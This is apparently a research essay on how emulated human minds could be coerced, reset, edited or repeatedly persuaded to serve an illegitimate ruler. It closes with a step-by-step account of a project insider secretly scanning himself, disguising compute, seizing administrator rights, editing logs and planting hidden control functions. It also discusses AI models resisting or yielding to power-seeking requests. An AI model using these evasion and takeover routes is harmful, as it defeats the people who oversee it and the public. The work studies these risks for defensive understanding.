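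Loyalty can also depend on circumstances. An aide who admires the ruler as a defender of the constitution may feel differently when the ruler suspends it. Since a saved state preserves loyalty to whoever was in power on the day of the scan, the aide's copies might be useless or dangerous to a successor.

### Testing copies in staged situations

Shulman proposes combining exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations with direct observation of the emulation software. The operator might let Ana discover a way to contact a journalist, or have a simulated colleague invite her to join a plot. Every test can start from the same saved state, so no copy has heard about earlier tests.

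At $40,000 an hour, 300 three-hour tests would cost $36 million. If Ana stayed loyal in all of them, the operator could be about 95% confident that she would betray it in fewer than 1% of similar situations. If 200 copies each faced one such situation a year, a rate just under 1% would still mean about two betrayals a year. The estimate also fails if the real situations differ from the staged ones, as they would in a crisis that nobody had foreseen.

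*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a fictional version of such a programme, in which a company called OpenMind builds a human emulation, Emma, from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Its engineers repeatedly trick her into thinking she has escaped and give her apparent chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her brain and test her again. They also check whether her values survive betrayal, social exclusion and bereavement.

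One stage of this takes about ten million years of Emma's experience. At $350 million per copy per year, it would cost $3.5 quadrillion, roughly 30 times the world's annual economic output. A real operator would have to use much cheaper copies or do far less testing.

Emma might guess that she is in a test and behave well until the company releases her. Bradley and Saad suggest that OpenMind could keep her unsure whether she is being tested even after her release, so that any chance to rebel might be a trap. This could deter disloyal copies without changing their loyalties, but it could also make copies worse at their jobs. If half the grid seems to be failing and Ana suspects a drill, she may hesitate, or try something she would never risk on a real network.

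Observing the software might expose a copy who was pretending. The operator could record Ana's brain while she told the truth and while she lied on request, then train a detector on the recordings. Ten thousand two-minute samples would cost about $13 million and would be far better data than neuroscientists have from any living person. But a lie told on request may look different from one told to protect a friend. The operator would also need to recheck the detector as Ana's brain changed.

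### Resets and the loss of learning

Resetting Ana requires no knowledge of her brain and costs about $180 in computing time. Shulman suggests letting each copy work for a short period, then replacing it with a fresh one from the same saved state, which would prevent "ideological drift". OpenMind erases Emma's memory even when she behaves well, so that she has no time to form a plan.

Resetting Ana erases what she has learned about her situation, but other people still remember what they learned about her. If a technician finds an argument that persuades her on Monday to keep a city's power on, it will probably work again on Tuesday, and on her copies in other control rooms. Ana could also leave messages for her successors in maintenance logs or code that no supervisor reads closely.

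Frequent resets also prevent her from learning on long tasks. If a briefing takes three hours, a copy that the operator resets every eight hours does five hours of useful work, while one that runs for 40 hours does 37. For a batch of short tasks, the operator can avoid repeating the briefing by saving her just after it. But in a six-month corruption investigation, she learns most of what she needs to know from the work. To keep that knowledge, the operator has to save her at the end of each week, along with any doubts she has developed.

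Even if drift had only a 1% chance of ending her loyalty each week, there would be a 41% chance of it ending within a year. The operator could repeat the 300 tests before approving each week's saved state, but this would cost $1.9 billion a year for each template, or $19 billion for the ten templates in the imagined interior ministry. That is more than a quarter of the cost of running all 200 copies.

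Each new copy of Ana could work from notes left by the previous one. But notes convey facts better than skill or judgement, and honest notes would also pass on the previous copy's objections. Daily resets therefore suit checking documents or guarding a door much better than running a ministry.

Hanson criticised Shulman's proposal in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He expects a workforce of short-lived copies to innovate much less, because copies that adapt to different jobs may have no easy way to merge what they have learned. If one copy of Ana learns the northern grid and another the southern, the operator may be unable to combine them into one engineer who knows both. A single version with the best average performance across jobs may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

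Hanson also doubts that shared values help as much as Shulman thinks. People with identical aims can still coordinate badly. Species and human organisations have generally enforced loyalty in small groups far better than in large ones, and finding and correcting every divergence in a big system could take a lot of resources. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits Shulman describes.

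These are good objections to Shulman's larger claim that groups of loyal copies might come to dominate a whole civilisation, but they matter less for a ruler with 200 copies. Hanson accepts that workers copied from one intensively trained person would find it easier to share values, and a ruler might need only a few such groups. Contracts are also a poor substitute for loyalty when the work is illegal, because the ruler can't ask an independent court to enforce an order to rig an election.

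### What copies see, hope for and fear

The operator decides what Ana sees and hears. Generating her surroundings takes little computing compared with running her brain, but inventing a consistent false world takes effort, even with AI systems to write it. The operator also has to give her accurate information where her work depends on it. Suppose the operator wants her to cut off a rebellious district and tells her the grid is overloaded. She can see from the frequency and the line currents that it isn't. If the operator falsifies those readings too, she can no longer run the grid safely.

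Dividing the work might hide its purpose better. One copy could list the lines that serve the district, another could plan a maintenance shutdown, and a third could schedule it. This would work for drafting, programming and much analysis, but badly in an emergency, when one person has to understand the whole situation.

An operator needs only ordinary knowledge of people to use rewards and threats. Ana might work harder for pleasant surroundings, time off or news of her children. A week's holiday for one copy would cost $6.7 million in computing time, but the operator could save that copy when the week ended and start every later copy from the saved state, so that they would all remember the holiday.

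Promises would be harder to use, because Ana could work out that the operator has a reason to break them. If it offered her a year of freedom after a month's work, it could save $350 million by resetting her instead, and she wouldn't remember the offer. Hanson suggests that emulated people could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists, including its starting resources and end date. But someone would have to be able to make the operator keep to those terms, and no one could if a ruler controlled the courts.

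Threatening copies with deletion is hard to combine with resetting them. A copy who regards the other copies as herself will accept resets calmly, but for the same reason she may not fear deletion. One who dreads deletion is easier to frighten but has more reason to resist every reset. A ruler could threaten Ana's living children instead, which might work on either kind of copy. But frightened experts can do their work badly in ways that only another expert would notice, so the operator would have to trust another expert to check it.

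### What drugs and brain stimulation change in people

Shulman's most ambitious suggestion is to alter the emulation software to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes, and then delete the failed copies. Imitating a drug requires a model of the chemistry it acts on. The emulation that needs 20,000 chips leaves out chemicals that alter whole brain regions, such as serotonin and dopamine, so the operator would first need a more detailed and expensive emulation.

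Experiments on living people show how little scientists know about which changes to make. In 2005 a team led by the economist Ernst Fehr reported that a nasal spray of oxytocin, a hormone that influences social behaviour, made people entrust more money to a stranger. According to the review *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, six studies had failed to replicate this by 2015. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) reported two failures to reproduce a very large effect from the same team's earlier work, which had measured trust by how securely people closed an envelope containing confidential information.

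In *Oxytocin and Trust*, Declerck, Boone and colleagues discuss their large 2020 replication. Their team, which included Fehr, found no general effect of oxytocin on trust. In *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*, Kroll and colleagues then tested 211 people and pooled the results with the 2020 data. Any effect among the combined 532 participants was too small for most laboratories to study.

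The evidence is better for a narrower claim, that oxytocin makes distrustful men more trusting. Vogt, Bengart and colleagues reported in *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust* (August 2026) that 359 distrustful men entrusted about 15% more money after taking the hormone. Adding an earlier sample of 219 raised the figure to 16.9%. The researchers had chosen their hypothesis in advance, so this is fairly good evidence, although Kroll and colleagues had found no sign that oxytocin's effect depended on people's usual level of trust. The new study included only men, and the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* acknowledges that nobody knows how the effect works. Dolan (2026), in *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences*, describes another August 2026 study, which suggested that oxytocin can make men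 more or less generous depending on how much adversity they faced in childhood.

Serotonin drugs may affect people's willingness to cause harm. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) asked volunteers to choose between money for themselves and electric shocks for themselves or a stranger. A single dose of the antidepressant citalopram raised the price they put on each shock to the stranger from 44p to 73p, or about half a standard deviation on the study's measure of harm aversion. It also raised the price they put on each shock to themselves from 35p to 60p, so it seems to have made them more averse to harm in general.

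Levodopa, which raises dopamine, had a weaker effect. It removed the extra concern that volunteers normally showed for the stranger, who received about ten more shocks over the experiment. That result only just reached statistical significance. The effects of such drugs are also hard to predict. A single dose of a drug like citalopram can lower serotonin in some parts of the brain, according to *Serotonin depletion amplifies distinct human social emotions*, which also found that the emotional effects of reducing serotonin vary with personality.

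Brain stimulation is no more precise. *tDCS effect on prosocial behavior* (Yuan, Tolomeo and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies in which researchers passed a weak current through the scalp. Stimulation meant to excite a brain region increased helpful, trusting or honest behaviour by 0.27 standard deviations, so a stimulated person would score higher than an unstimulated one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Stimulation meant to suppress a region reduced such behaviour by 0.19 standard deviations, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Yuan and colleagues found little sign of publication bias, but it is hard to rule out when the studies are small and their results conflict.

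*Neuromodulation of the right temporoparietal junction alters amygdala functional connectivity* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 41 volunteers were ordered to press a button that started an animation of one person hurting another. After stimulation intended to suppress a brain region that helps people understand other minds, they pressed it in 3.066 seconds instead of 3.11. The experiment measured how quickly they obeyed but did not test whether anyone would refuse.

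Stimulation sometimes has opposite effects on closely related behaviours. Ruff, Ugazio and Fehr (2013), in *Changing social norm compliance with noninvasive brain stimulation*, found that stimulating part of the right frontal lobe made people follow a fairness norm more when others could punish them and less when nobody could. An operator who used the same method might make Ana easier to control with threats but less reliable when unobserved. In *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, a weaker current made moral judgements harsher and a stronger one made them more lenient.

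None of these experiments measured lasting loyalty to a particular person. They also used crude tools: a nasal spray or an electrode on the scalp affects millions of cells at once, while an operator could change a single synapse in a copy. The weak results therefore leave open whether precise editing would work, but they do show that nobody yet knows which synapses to change.

### Why a writable brain is still hard to edit

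An operator could read the strength of every synapse in Ana's emulation without knowing what any of them does. Memories and habits depend on many synapses working together, and the same synapse can contribute to many of them, so the operator couldn't simply look up which synapses make her loyal.

Brain scans suggest that the activity linked to refusing orders is spread widely across the brain. In Tricoche, Rovai and Caspar's *When the brain says "No!"* (2024), an experimenter ordered 57 young adults to give another person mildly painful shocks, for five cents a shock. Those who refused more often showed more activity in several regions linked to empathy, guilt and understanding other people's thoughts. These are correlations across a group, so they don't show that changing any one region would make a person obey.

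A second study, *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues, 2025), compared the civilians with 53 Belgian officer cadets. The cadets refused less often, and those who did refuse relied on partly different brain regions. An edit that made a civilian engineer obedient might therefore fail on an army officer.

In early trials, no participant refused an order, apparently because they didn't want to spoil the experiment, so the researchers began telling participants that they were free to refuse. If one sentence can change behaviour that much, an operator may get more obedience by controlling what copies think they are allowed to do than by editing their brains.

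Editing could also damage the skills that make a copy valuable. Ana uses her understanding of other minds to notice when a colleague is hiding a mistake, or to predict how a hospital manager will react to a power cut. Weakening that understanding to reduce her sympathy for the ruler's victims might make her a worse engineer. Hanson doubts that values can easily be separated from the rest of a large mind. He also points out that genetic and cultural evolution have long pushed people towards loyalty to their teams, so pushing them further may reduce their mental agility.

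Unlike a brain surgeon, an operator could undo every mistake. It could test a thousand edits for an hour each, at a total cost of $40 million, and then run full tests on the best ten for another $360 million, which a government could afford. But a thousand edits would cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of changes to 170 trillion synapses, and an hour's test would miss damage that took months to appear.

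The operator might search more efficiently by borrowing a method from AI training, which calculates how a small change to each connection would affect a chosen response. This might make Ana say "yes" to a particular order. Loyalty is much harder to specify, because it involves what she would do over months in situations nobody has described. Keeping the edited copies that passed the tests would also favour any that had become better at pretending to be loyal.

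If a search succeeded, the operator would only have to run it once per template, because the same edit would work on every copy started from that saved state. Shulman expects some edits to depend on one person's peculiarities and others to work on unrelated people. Edits that worked on everyone would be far more dangerous, because the operator could then choose templates entirely for their skill.

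### The moral objection to engineering obedience

Bradley and Saad argue that making Emma safe would wrong her in at least ten ways. OpenMind creates her for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her and watches her thoughts. It also exploits her labour, confines her, limits her abilities and gives her no political voice. They argue that an ethical developer would have to avoid or justify every one of these wrongs, but they don't claim that this is impossible.

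OpenMind could reply that Emma's life is good overall and that she would not otherwise exist. Bradley and Saad answer that pleasure doesn't cancel a wrong, just as giving a colleague a generous pay rise doesn't entitle someone to punch them. Happiness for a later version of Emma also doesn't benefit the versions the engineers have already deleted.

To make Emma want the work, or at least consent to it, the company would have to shape her mind before she could agree to the shaping. She also couldn't give informed consent to a process that depends on deceiving her. Before her scan, Ana could agree to be edited, but she would have to accept deceptions that nobody could describe to her in advance, and a copy with engineered loyalties could no longer meaningfully reconsider.

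Some people doubt that an emulation would be conscious. Bradley and Saad think that even a 1% chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's would require a justification, given how many copies the process uses and how long they live.

The best defence of OpenMind is that an emulation with dangerous goals might cause a catastrophe. Bradley and Saad are sceptical, because people have often used the good of their own group to excuse atrocities against outsiders. OpenMind might also argue that treating Emma well would let less ethical rivals overtake it, but if every company reasoned that way, they would intensify the race they feared. The safety defence is weaker still for a ruler who edits Ana to obey illegitimate orders, because the edit is meant to remove her conscience, which helps protect the public.

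## Whether emulated people could refuse illegitimate orders

A ruler's own forces have sometimes refused orders out of conscience. In two well-documented cases from the last years of communist rule in Europe, the people who disobeyed had advantages that an emulated person might lack.

### Moscow and Leipzig

On 19 August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials, including the head of the KGB security service, seized power from President Mikhail Gorbachev. Boris Yeltsin, president of the Russian republic, resisted from the Russian parliament building in Moscow. The Associated Press article *Yeltsin Says Yes to 20 Men Who Had the Guts to Say No* gives Yeltsin's account of the following night. The KGB called in about 20 commanders of its elite Alpha unit one by one and threatened them with court martial and execution. All of them refused to storm the building, and they refused again when their superiors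 gathered them in a gym. The attack was postponed from 6 p.m. to 3 a.m., and the coup collapsed soon after dawn.

Yeltsin had reason to tell a heroic story. Sergei Stepashin, who led an official inquiry into the KGB, gave a different account in hearings published as *Supreme Soviet Investigation of the 1991 Coup*. He testified that the final order to storm the building never came. Alpha could have taken the building, he said, but thousands of civilians would have been killed or injured.

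Stepashin gave more credit to quiet disobedience. The KGB had a list of about 40 people to detain on the first day, but its officers detained only a few. About 70% of its regional branches in Russia did not support the coup, after they received a message on the first morning to obey only Yeltsin. Vasilyeva, in *25 years on, Russians tell of how they defeated a coup*, quotes a former KGB major whose colleagues got drunk, called in sick or spent hours outside smoking. The major explained that drinking on duty could end a career but wouldn't send anyone to prison.

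The officers who refused had mixed motives. Pavel Grachev, who commanded the airborne troops, refused an order to arrest Yeltsin and then telephoned Alpha's commander, who agreed to refuse too. The journalist Alexander Golts argues in *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (The Moscow Times, 2011) that Grachev mainly wanted to end up on the winning side. Officers also remembered that a general had taken the blame for breaking up a demonstration in 1989 on the Kremlin's orders, and the plotters of 1991 would not put their orders in writing. One tank officer reached the parliament without knowing why his battalion was there, learned the reason from protesters, and changed sides with six tanks.

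In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the East German authorities assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers and militia to stop a demonstration. *9 October in Leipzig* describes rumours of waiting tanks and an order to shoot. More than 70,000 people marched anyway. Hertle argues in *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* that the size of the crowd broke the forces' will to act. The police chief got the interior minister's permission to protect his own men instead of attacking. The Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989* gives more credit to the acting local party secretary, who revoked the order to act when the country's leader could not be reached by phone.

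Many of the militia, who were part-time fighters from local workplaces, had already stayed at home or joined the other side, leaving five units at between 40.2% and 58.3% of full strength. Activists had also distributed 30,000 leaflets asking both demonstrators and security forces to avoid violence.

In both cities, people could find out what their orders meant and talk to one another. They had reason to expect that others would refuse, and a fair chance of surviving if they refused too.

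### Obedience in the laboratory

Stanley Milgram's experiments of 1961 and 1962 tested some of these conditions on ordinary people. An experimenter told volunteers to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock after each wrong answer, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 versions of the experiment with 740 participants, of whom 43.6% went all the way. The rate varied enormously between versions:

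| Version | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else gave the shocks while the participant read the questions | 37 of 40 |
| Two peers urged the participant to obey | 29 of 40 |
| Baseline, with the learner crying out in another room | 25 of 40 |
| Participant held the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter left the room | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters gave conflicting orders | 4 of 20 |
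| Learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two peers refused to continue | 4 of 40 |

Obedience has remained high since Milgram's experiments. Burger's *Replicating Milgram* (2009) stopped each session at 150 volts, the point of the learner's first protest, to protect the volunteers. According to The NESS (2008), 70% of them gave that shock, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's volunteers, a difference that could be due to chance. *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?*, by Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues, repeated the experiment in Poland, where 90% went to 150 volts, according to Pacific Standard's *Our Ongoing Willingness to Obey Morally Objectionable Orders*. Real shocks don't seem to deter people either. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* followed earlier experiments by the same researcher, in which only 27 of about 800 volunteers disobeyed orders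 to give real shocks.

It is less certain whether seeing peers refuse makes people more likely to refuse. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* notes that Burger's participants obeyed just as often after watching someone else refuse. Milgram found that obedience dropped, but that finding rests on 40 people. The results may differ because Milgram showed participants two refusers and Burger showed them one.

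Critics also dispute what the experiments measured. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) reports that in 91 recorded conversations held straight afterwards, most obedient participants said they had carried on because they believed nobody was really being hurt. PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026) reports that David Kaposi and David Sumeghy studied audio from 136 sessions and found that none of the obedient participants followed the full procedure. Some read out the next question while the learner was screaming, so he couldn't have heard it. Robbins, in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, adds that every participant who was told they had no choice stopped.

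These findings are evidence against the idea that people obey automatically. But the participants who broke the rules kept giving the shocks, so breaking the rules would have done little to protect a real learner.

### The same conditions inside a data centre

The tank officer in Moscow learned what his orders meant from people in the street, but Ana would depend mostly on what the operator told her. The operator could deceive her by saying that an order is an exercise, which would be much easier than inventing a false world. If she rehearsed cutting off a different district every week, the operator could one day connect her controls to the real grid. She would then obey for the same reason as the participants in Milgram's experiments who thought nobody was being hurt.

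An emulated official would also be far from her victims, and would never see the people whose arrests she approved. In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell as the learner came closer to the participant, and it was highest when someone else gave the shocks.

Grachev could telephone to ask what Alpha would do, but copies could contact one another only through channels the operator controls, and the operator could forge the replies. Milgram's figures suggest that hiding refusals would help the operator more than inventing enthusiastic colleagues. Peers who urged obedience raised the number of obedient participants only from 25 to 29, while peers who refused cut it to 4. Bet On It's *Milgram's "Obedience to Authority" Replicates* quotes Burger's explanation that people in an unfamiliar situation look for clues about how to act, and that in the baseline version they had only the experimenter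 to go by. A copy could have only the operator to go by for her whole existence.

The similarity that would help copies of the same person coordinate a coup would also help them refuse to take part in one, and they could go on strike together without communicating. The operator could prevent this by telling each copy a different story, or by not telling the copies about each other.

A copy who doesn't mind being reset might even be less afraid to refuse than a KGB officer was. But the commanders' refusals lasted because everyone in the gym remembered them and the commanders' superiors had no second Alpha unit to ask, whereas a reset would erase Ana's memory of refusing.

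### Three hundred attempts

Suppose Ana is very hard to corrupt, and any one attempt to win her compliance has only a 1% chance of success. The operator can reset her after each refusal and try a new approach: a forged court order, a story about terrorists, an appeal from a friend. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

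If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A ten-minute attempt costs about $6,850 in computing, including the reset. Running six copies in parallel would allow more than 300 attempts in the nine hours between 6 p.m. and 3 a.m., when the plotters in Moscow kept postponing their attack.

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts needed for a 95% chance | Cost |
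|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | $2 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $21 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $205 million |

A government could afford even the number of attempts in the last row. However, the calculation depends heavily on the attempts being independent, and attempts on identical copies are not. If the software contains no randomness, two copies that start from the same state and receive the same message will give the same answer, so 300 identical attempts count as one. The operator therefore has to vary the message, but copies with the same conscience will judge every version.

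Suppose nobody knows how firm Ana is. There is a 90% chance that no argument would ever move her, and a 10% chance that each new argument has a one in ten chance of working. A single attempt still has a 1% chance of success on average. But the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is now only about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that none of them can work.

People seem less firm about refusing to cause minor harm. Tricoche and colleagues studied 53 Belgian officer cadets, each of whom received dozens of orders to give someone a mild shock. Every cadet refused at least once, but only six refused more than 90% of the time. Most obeyed an order on some occasions and refused much the same order on others. They might have been more consistent if ordered to fire on a crowd.

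The operator also learns from each refusal, so the fiftieth attempt should be better than the first. This could make 300 attempts more dangerous than the formula implies, unless nothing would persuade the emulated person to comply.

Once Ana agrees, the operator can save her in that state and start as many copies from it as the chips allow, all of whom remember having just said yes. Saving also makes it much easier to lead her through a series of crimes. Suppose a plan needs her to agree to ten decisions, and she has an independent 1% chance of agreeing to each. The chance that she would agree to all ten is one in 10^20. But an operator who saves her after each yes needs about 100 attempts per decision, or 1,000 in total, which would cost about $7 million.

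An emulated person who has agreed to an order might still change their mind while carrying it out. If Ana agreed because she believed there were terrorists in the district, she may stop cooperating when she notices that the only calls coming in are from a hospital. The operator can go back to the saved state in which she agreed, but it can't undo the hospital's power cut, and by then people outside may know what is happening. Repeated attempts therefore work best on decisions that are quick to carry out, such as signing a decree or handing over a password, and less well on a public campaign that lasts for months.

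### Caplan and Hanson on docile slaves

An operator might avoid having to persuade anyone by copying people who rarely refuse. In a 2016 critique of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that owners would do this by picking the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who are content to serve. Hanson disagreed, and the two debated it on their blogs for weeks.

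In a follow-up post, Caplan set out the reasoning in five steps:

1. Most people would not regard emulations as human, so the law wouldn't either.
2. Humans would at first decide whose brains to copy and what conditions the copies wake up in. Without moral or legal barriers, self-interest would guide them, and slavery would be one of their options.
3. The only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that owners don't know how much each worker can really do. This matters even less if they can select docile people.
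4. Copying removes that ignorance. An owner can run a few dozen copies with life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and then threaten all later copies with pain if they do less.
5. Competition would make kindness more and more expensive, and docile workers would be unlikely to rebel.

Caplan doesn't think emulations would be conscious, so he regards this as a wonderful outcome for humans. He later added that people would probably treat emulations worse than they treat animals, more like characters in a video game. Docility would also save owners the cost of frightening workers into compliance.

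In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson replied by reviewing the economics of slavery. Total control backed by pain worked for rowing a galley or picking cotton, where an overseer can easily see how much a slave has done. When the work was complex, owners let slaves decide the details, rarely hurt them, and often let them keep some of their earnings, because skilled work depends on motivation and gives a resentful worker many chances for sabotage. Even in the Roman Empire and the American South, by Hanson's figures, only about 10% of people were slaves. Most emulated jobs would be complex, so Hanson expects debt to suit employers better than ownership.

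Hanson also doubts that docility is very useful in workers. Psychologists associate it with agreeableness, which helps in most jobs, but also with neuroticism, which makes people less productive. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he says that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and challenges Caplan to cite evidence that robot-like workers do best.

In his reply, Hanson also expects the first people scanned to be successful volunteers at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. Because the scan kills them, he argues in *Caplan Debate Status* that either they expect their copies to be treated decently or someone kills them against their will.

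Caplan's best counterexample is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who did extremely complex work in fear of execution. Caplan also conceded, as Hanson notes, that Soviet and Nazi slaves were normally unproductive. More damagingly, Hanson himself conceded that if the law came to allow slavery, copies of a single productive slave could fill a whole sector of the economy. It would then hardly matter how few people were willing to serve.

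In a reader comment on Caplan's five steps, Peter McCluskey questioned whether slow human owners could supervise fast workers. If an owner checked once a day, ordinary emulated workers would go three or four years of their own time between inspections, like sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries, and their top managers might do thousands of years of work. McCluskey expected those managers to sympathise with their emulated workers, and thought a company under close human control would be too slow to compete.

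McCluskey's objection depends on copies running at around a thousand times human speed. On present chips a copy might run at one to three times human speed, so a daily check would leave her unwatched for at most three days of her own time. The owner could also pause her during inspections or have AI systems watch her. The objection would become serious only with much faster hardware, and it would then also apply to a ruler, who could not pause an emulated ministry every few minutes without giving up most of the speed.

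Caplan argued that if each generation of fast emulations had just a 0.5% chance of turning on humanity, the risk would reach about 40% in one human year, or roughly 100 generations. Running thousands of copies would add to the owners' risk, because each copy would have chances to rebel and one success might be enough. Resetting a copy can't stop her from acting on an opportunity before the reset.

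Hanson's case is stronger for a competitive economy, where a firm that terrorises its engineers should lose business to one that pays them. But a ruler who wants to rig an election doesn't face that competition, and may accept slow, unimaginative work from people who don't ask questions. Hanson's volunteers also expected the law to protect them, and the ruler may have taken over the courts since they were scanned. For a small group trying to hold on to power, Caplan's forecast seems more accurate, at least for routine tasks. The ruler would still need creative people for weapons design or intelligence, and Hanson's argument about motivation fully applies to them.

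### Which forms of resistance survive

People can refuse to be scanned, and the operator can't reset them and ask again, as it could with an emulation. If someone refuses, the operator has no copy on which to test hundreds of approaches in an afternoon. Scanning that person by force would probably produce a hostile copy.

Refusing to be scanned works only if everyone with the necessary skill refuses. If 19,999 of a country's 20,000 grid engineers refuse, the operator can still run every control room with copies of the remaining one. A boycott would work better in small professions, where the few people who can do the work know one another. It would also have to start early, since nobody can withdraw a scan that the operator already holds.

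A template who does agree could prepare to refuse illegitimate orders. Ana might resolve, years before her scan, never to cut power to homes on anyone's orders, whatever the reason. This rule would make the operator's attempts to persuade her much less independent, because a forged court order and a story about terrorists would fail for the same reason. But she would also refuse in a real emergency, such as a fault that will destroy the whole grid unless she disconnects a city. She could ask for a way to verify such emergencies, but she would have little reason to trust it while running on the operator's machines.

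Emulated people could still quietly sabotage some kinds of work. A copy couldn't call in sick, but she could work slowly, deliberately overlook an obvious suspect or design a part that fails after a year. Copies might not need to coordinate, because those made from the same brain state would tend to think of the same tricks. This similarity would also make the sabotage harder to detect by comparing copies. If all the copies in Caplan's trial run held back, the owner would set the standard too low.

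The operator would have other ways to catch sabotage. It would know how well Ana worked before her scan, and it could compare her work with that of another engineer's copies or an AI system. Sabotage is therefore most promising when the work is difficult and its results take months to appear, as in weapons research. If a lawyer's copy left a loophole in a decree, another lawyer would probably close it the same day. Milgram's participants also show that people can break many of the rules around a harmful act and still commit it.

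Open refusal would achieve the least on its own. It could buy time if the operator had only one template for an urgent job and a few minutes to persuade the emulated person. Otherwise, its effect would depend on someone outside finding out. A technician who saw in the logs that Ana had refused the same order 200 times would have strong evidence that something was wrong, and could walk out. The half-empty militia units in Leipzig suggest that the remaining protection would lie with the guards, police officers and repair crews who still have bodies and can go home.

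### Training AI models to refuse

AI developers are trying to build this kind of refusal into their systems. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how much AI models help users who want to shift power, notes that Anthropic's policies forbid assisting illegitimate concentrations of power. The main example is the company's January 2026 constitution, which it uses to train its Claude models. If the training works, a ruler who replaced officials with AI would face some of the same resistance that the plotters met in Moscow.

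AI models still have trouble telling which orders are legitimate. *PowerBench* cites a study in which eight models generally favoured democratic leaders but grew more favourable to authoritarian ones when the researchers wrote in Mandarin. Refusal can also help enforce an unjust law. In one exchange from *Blind Refusal* (2026), an OpenAI model refuses to help a volunteer disable a truck's tracking device. The volunteer leaves water in the desert for refugees and wants to disable the device because a new law treats the deliveries as a crime.

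AI models are as vulnerable as Ana to resets and repeated attempts, because a user can open a new conversation and rephrase a request as often as the developer allows. Developers can test a model against thousands of such attempts before release and retrain it where it gives in. But anyone who controls the model's weights can also retrain it to obey, while an operator who held Ana's scan would have to keep looking for an argument she accepts.

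## Project insiders who emulate themselves first

If an insider is the first person emulated, the copy starts with the insider's aims and doesn't have to be persuaded to share them. Suppose Viktor is head of engineering at the first project to emulate a human successfully. If he wants power, every copy of him will want it too, and will know how the project's computers work and who guards them.

Viktor would also be among the first to know that the method worked. Forethought points out that AI companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and an emulation project could similarly keep its success quiet. Its staff would manage the scanning queue, and a few of them would have administrator rights, which let them start programs, assign chips and alter logs.

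Some insiders may want to be scanned for reasons unrelated to politics. Air & Space's *The Quest to Upload Your Mind Into the Digital Space* describes Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist who at 43 hoped to upload his own mind because he wanted to be around in a hundred years. If the field attracts people like him, scanning projects may have volunteers on their own staff.

### From one scan to control of the project

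| Step | What the insider needs | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | A place in the queue, about a year of the plant's time and a living ally | Family, doctors, whoever receives the body |
| First copy | The emulation software and about 20,000 chips | Whoever assigns computing time |
| Control of its own computers | Administrator rights | Other administrators, the cloud provider |
| More copies | Another 20,000 chips for each | Finance staff, teams whose own work slows down |
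| Control of later scans and software | A say over templates and software updates | Scientists who review updates, outside auditors |

Viktor will be dead during the scan, so someone else has to complete it and start the copy. That person could betray him by leaving the file on a disk, or by starting a copy without the promised passwords. An AI agent might do the job instead, if Viktor could trust it.

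It is hard to hide a brain scan but fairly easy to disguise whose brain is being scanned. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a one-year scan would employ 1,000 to 2,000 people to process about 1.2 million blocks of tissue. They would all know that a brain was being scanned, but a technician can't tell whose brain a cubic millimetre of tissue came from. Viktor's ally could switch the labels so that his brain is scanned in place of an approved volunteer's. A faster scan would attract more attention, because finishing in three months takes about four times as many microscopes and workers.

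Computing time is easier to disguise. Twenty thousand chips were about 1% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and an ally could book that many under the pretext of a software test. Forethought expects senior figures in AI projects to have a lot of influence over who gets computing power.

Viktor's copy is as helpless as Ana's until it has administrator rights. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) argues that conscious emulations would probably be vulnerable and that this problem has received too little attention. With administrator rights, the copy would be its own operator and could block resets, edit the logs and store backups where other staff wouldn't look. The staff could still cut the power, but they would have to know there was a reason to.

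Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, notes that copies don't have to grow up, so a population of emulations could double in days or less. Going from one copy to 200 takes fewer than eight doublings, but Viktor would run out of chips much sooner. If he could secretly use 5% of a fleet of 1.7 million chips, he could run four copies.

Four copies of project insiders would be too few to run a ministry, but they could influence every later emulation. They might add a hidden function to the emulation software that let them pause or read any mind running on it. They might also move sympathetic people up the queue for scanning. Hanson (1994) thought that if scanning a new person cost far more than copying an existing emulation, copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job, because they would have more experience and a proven record.

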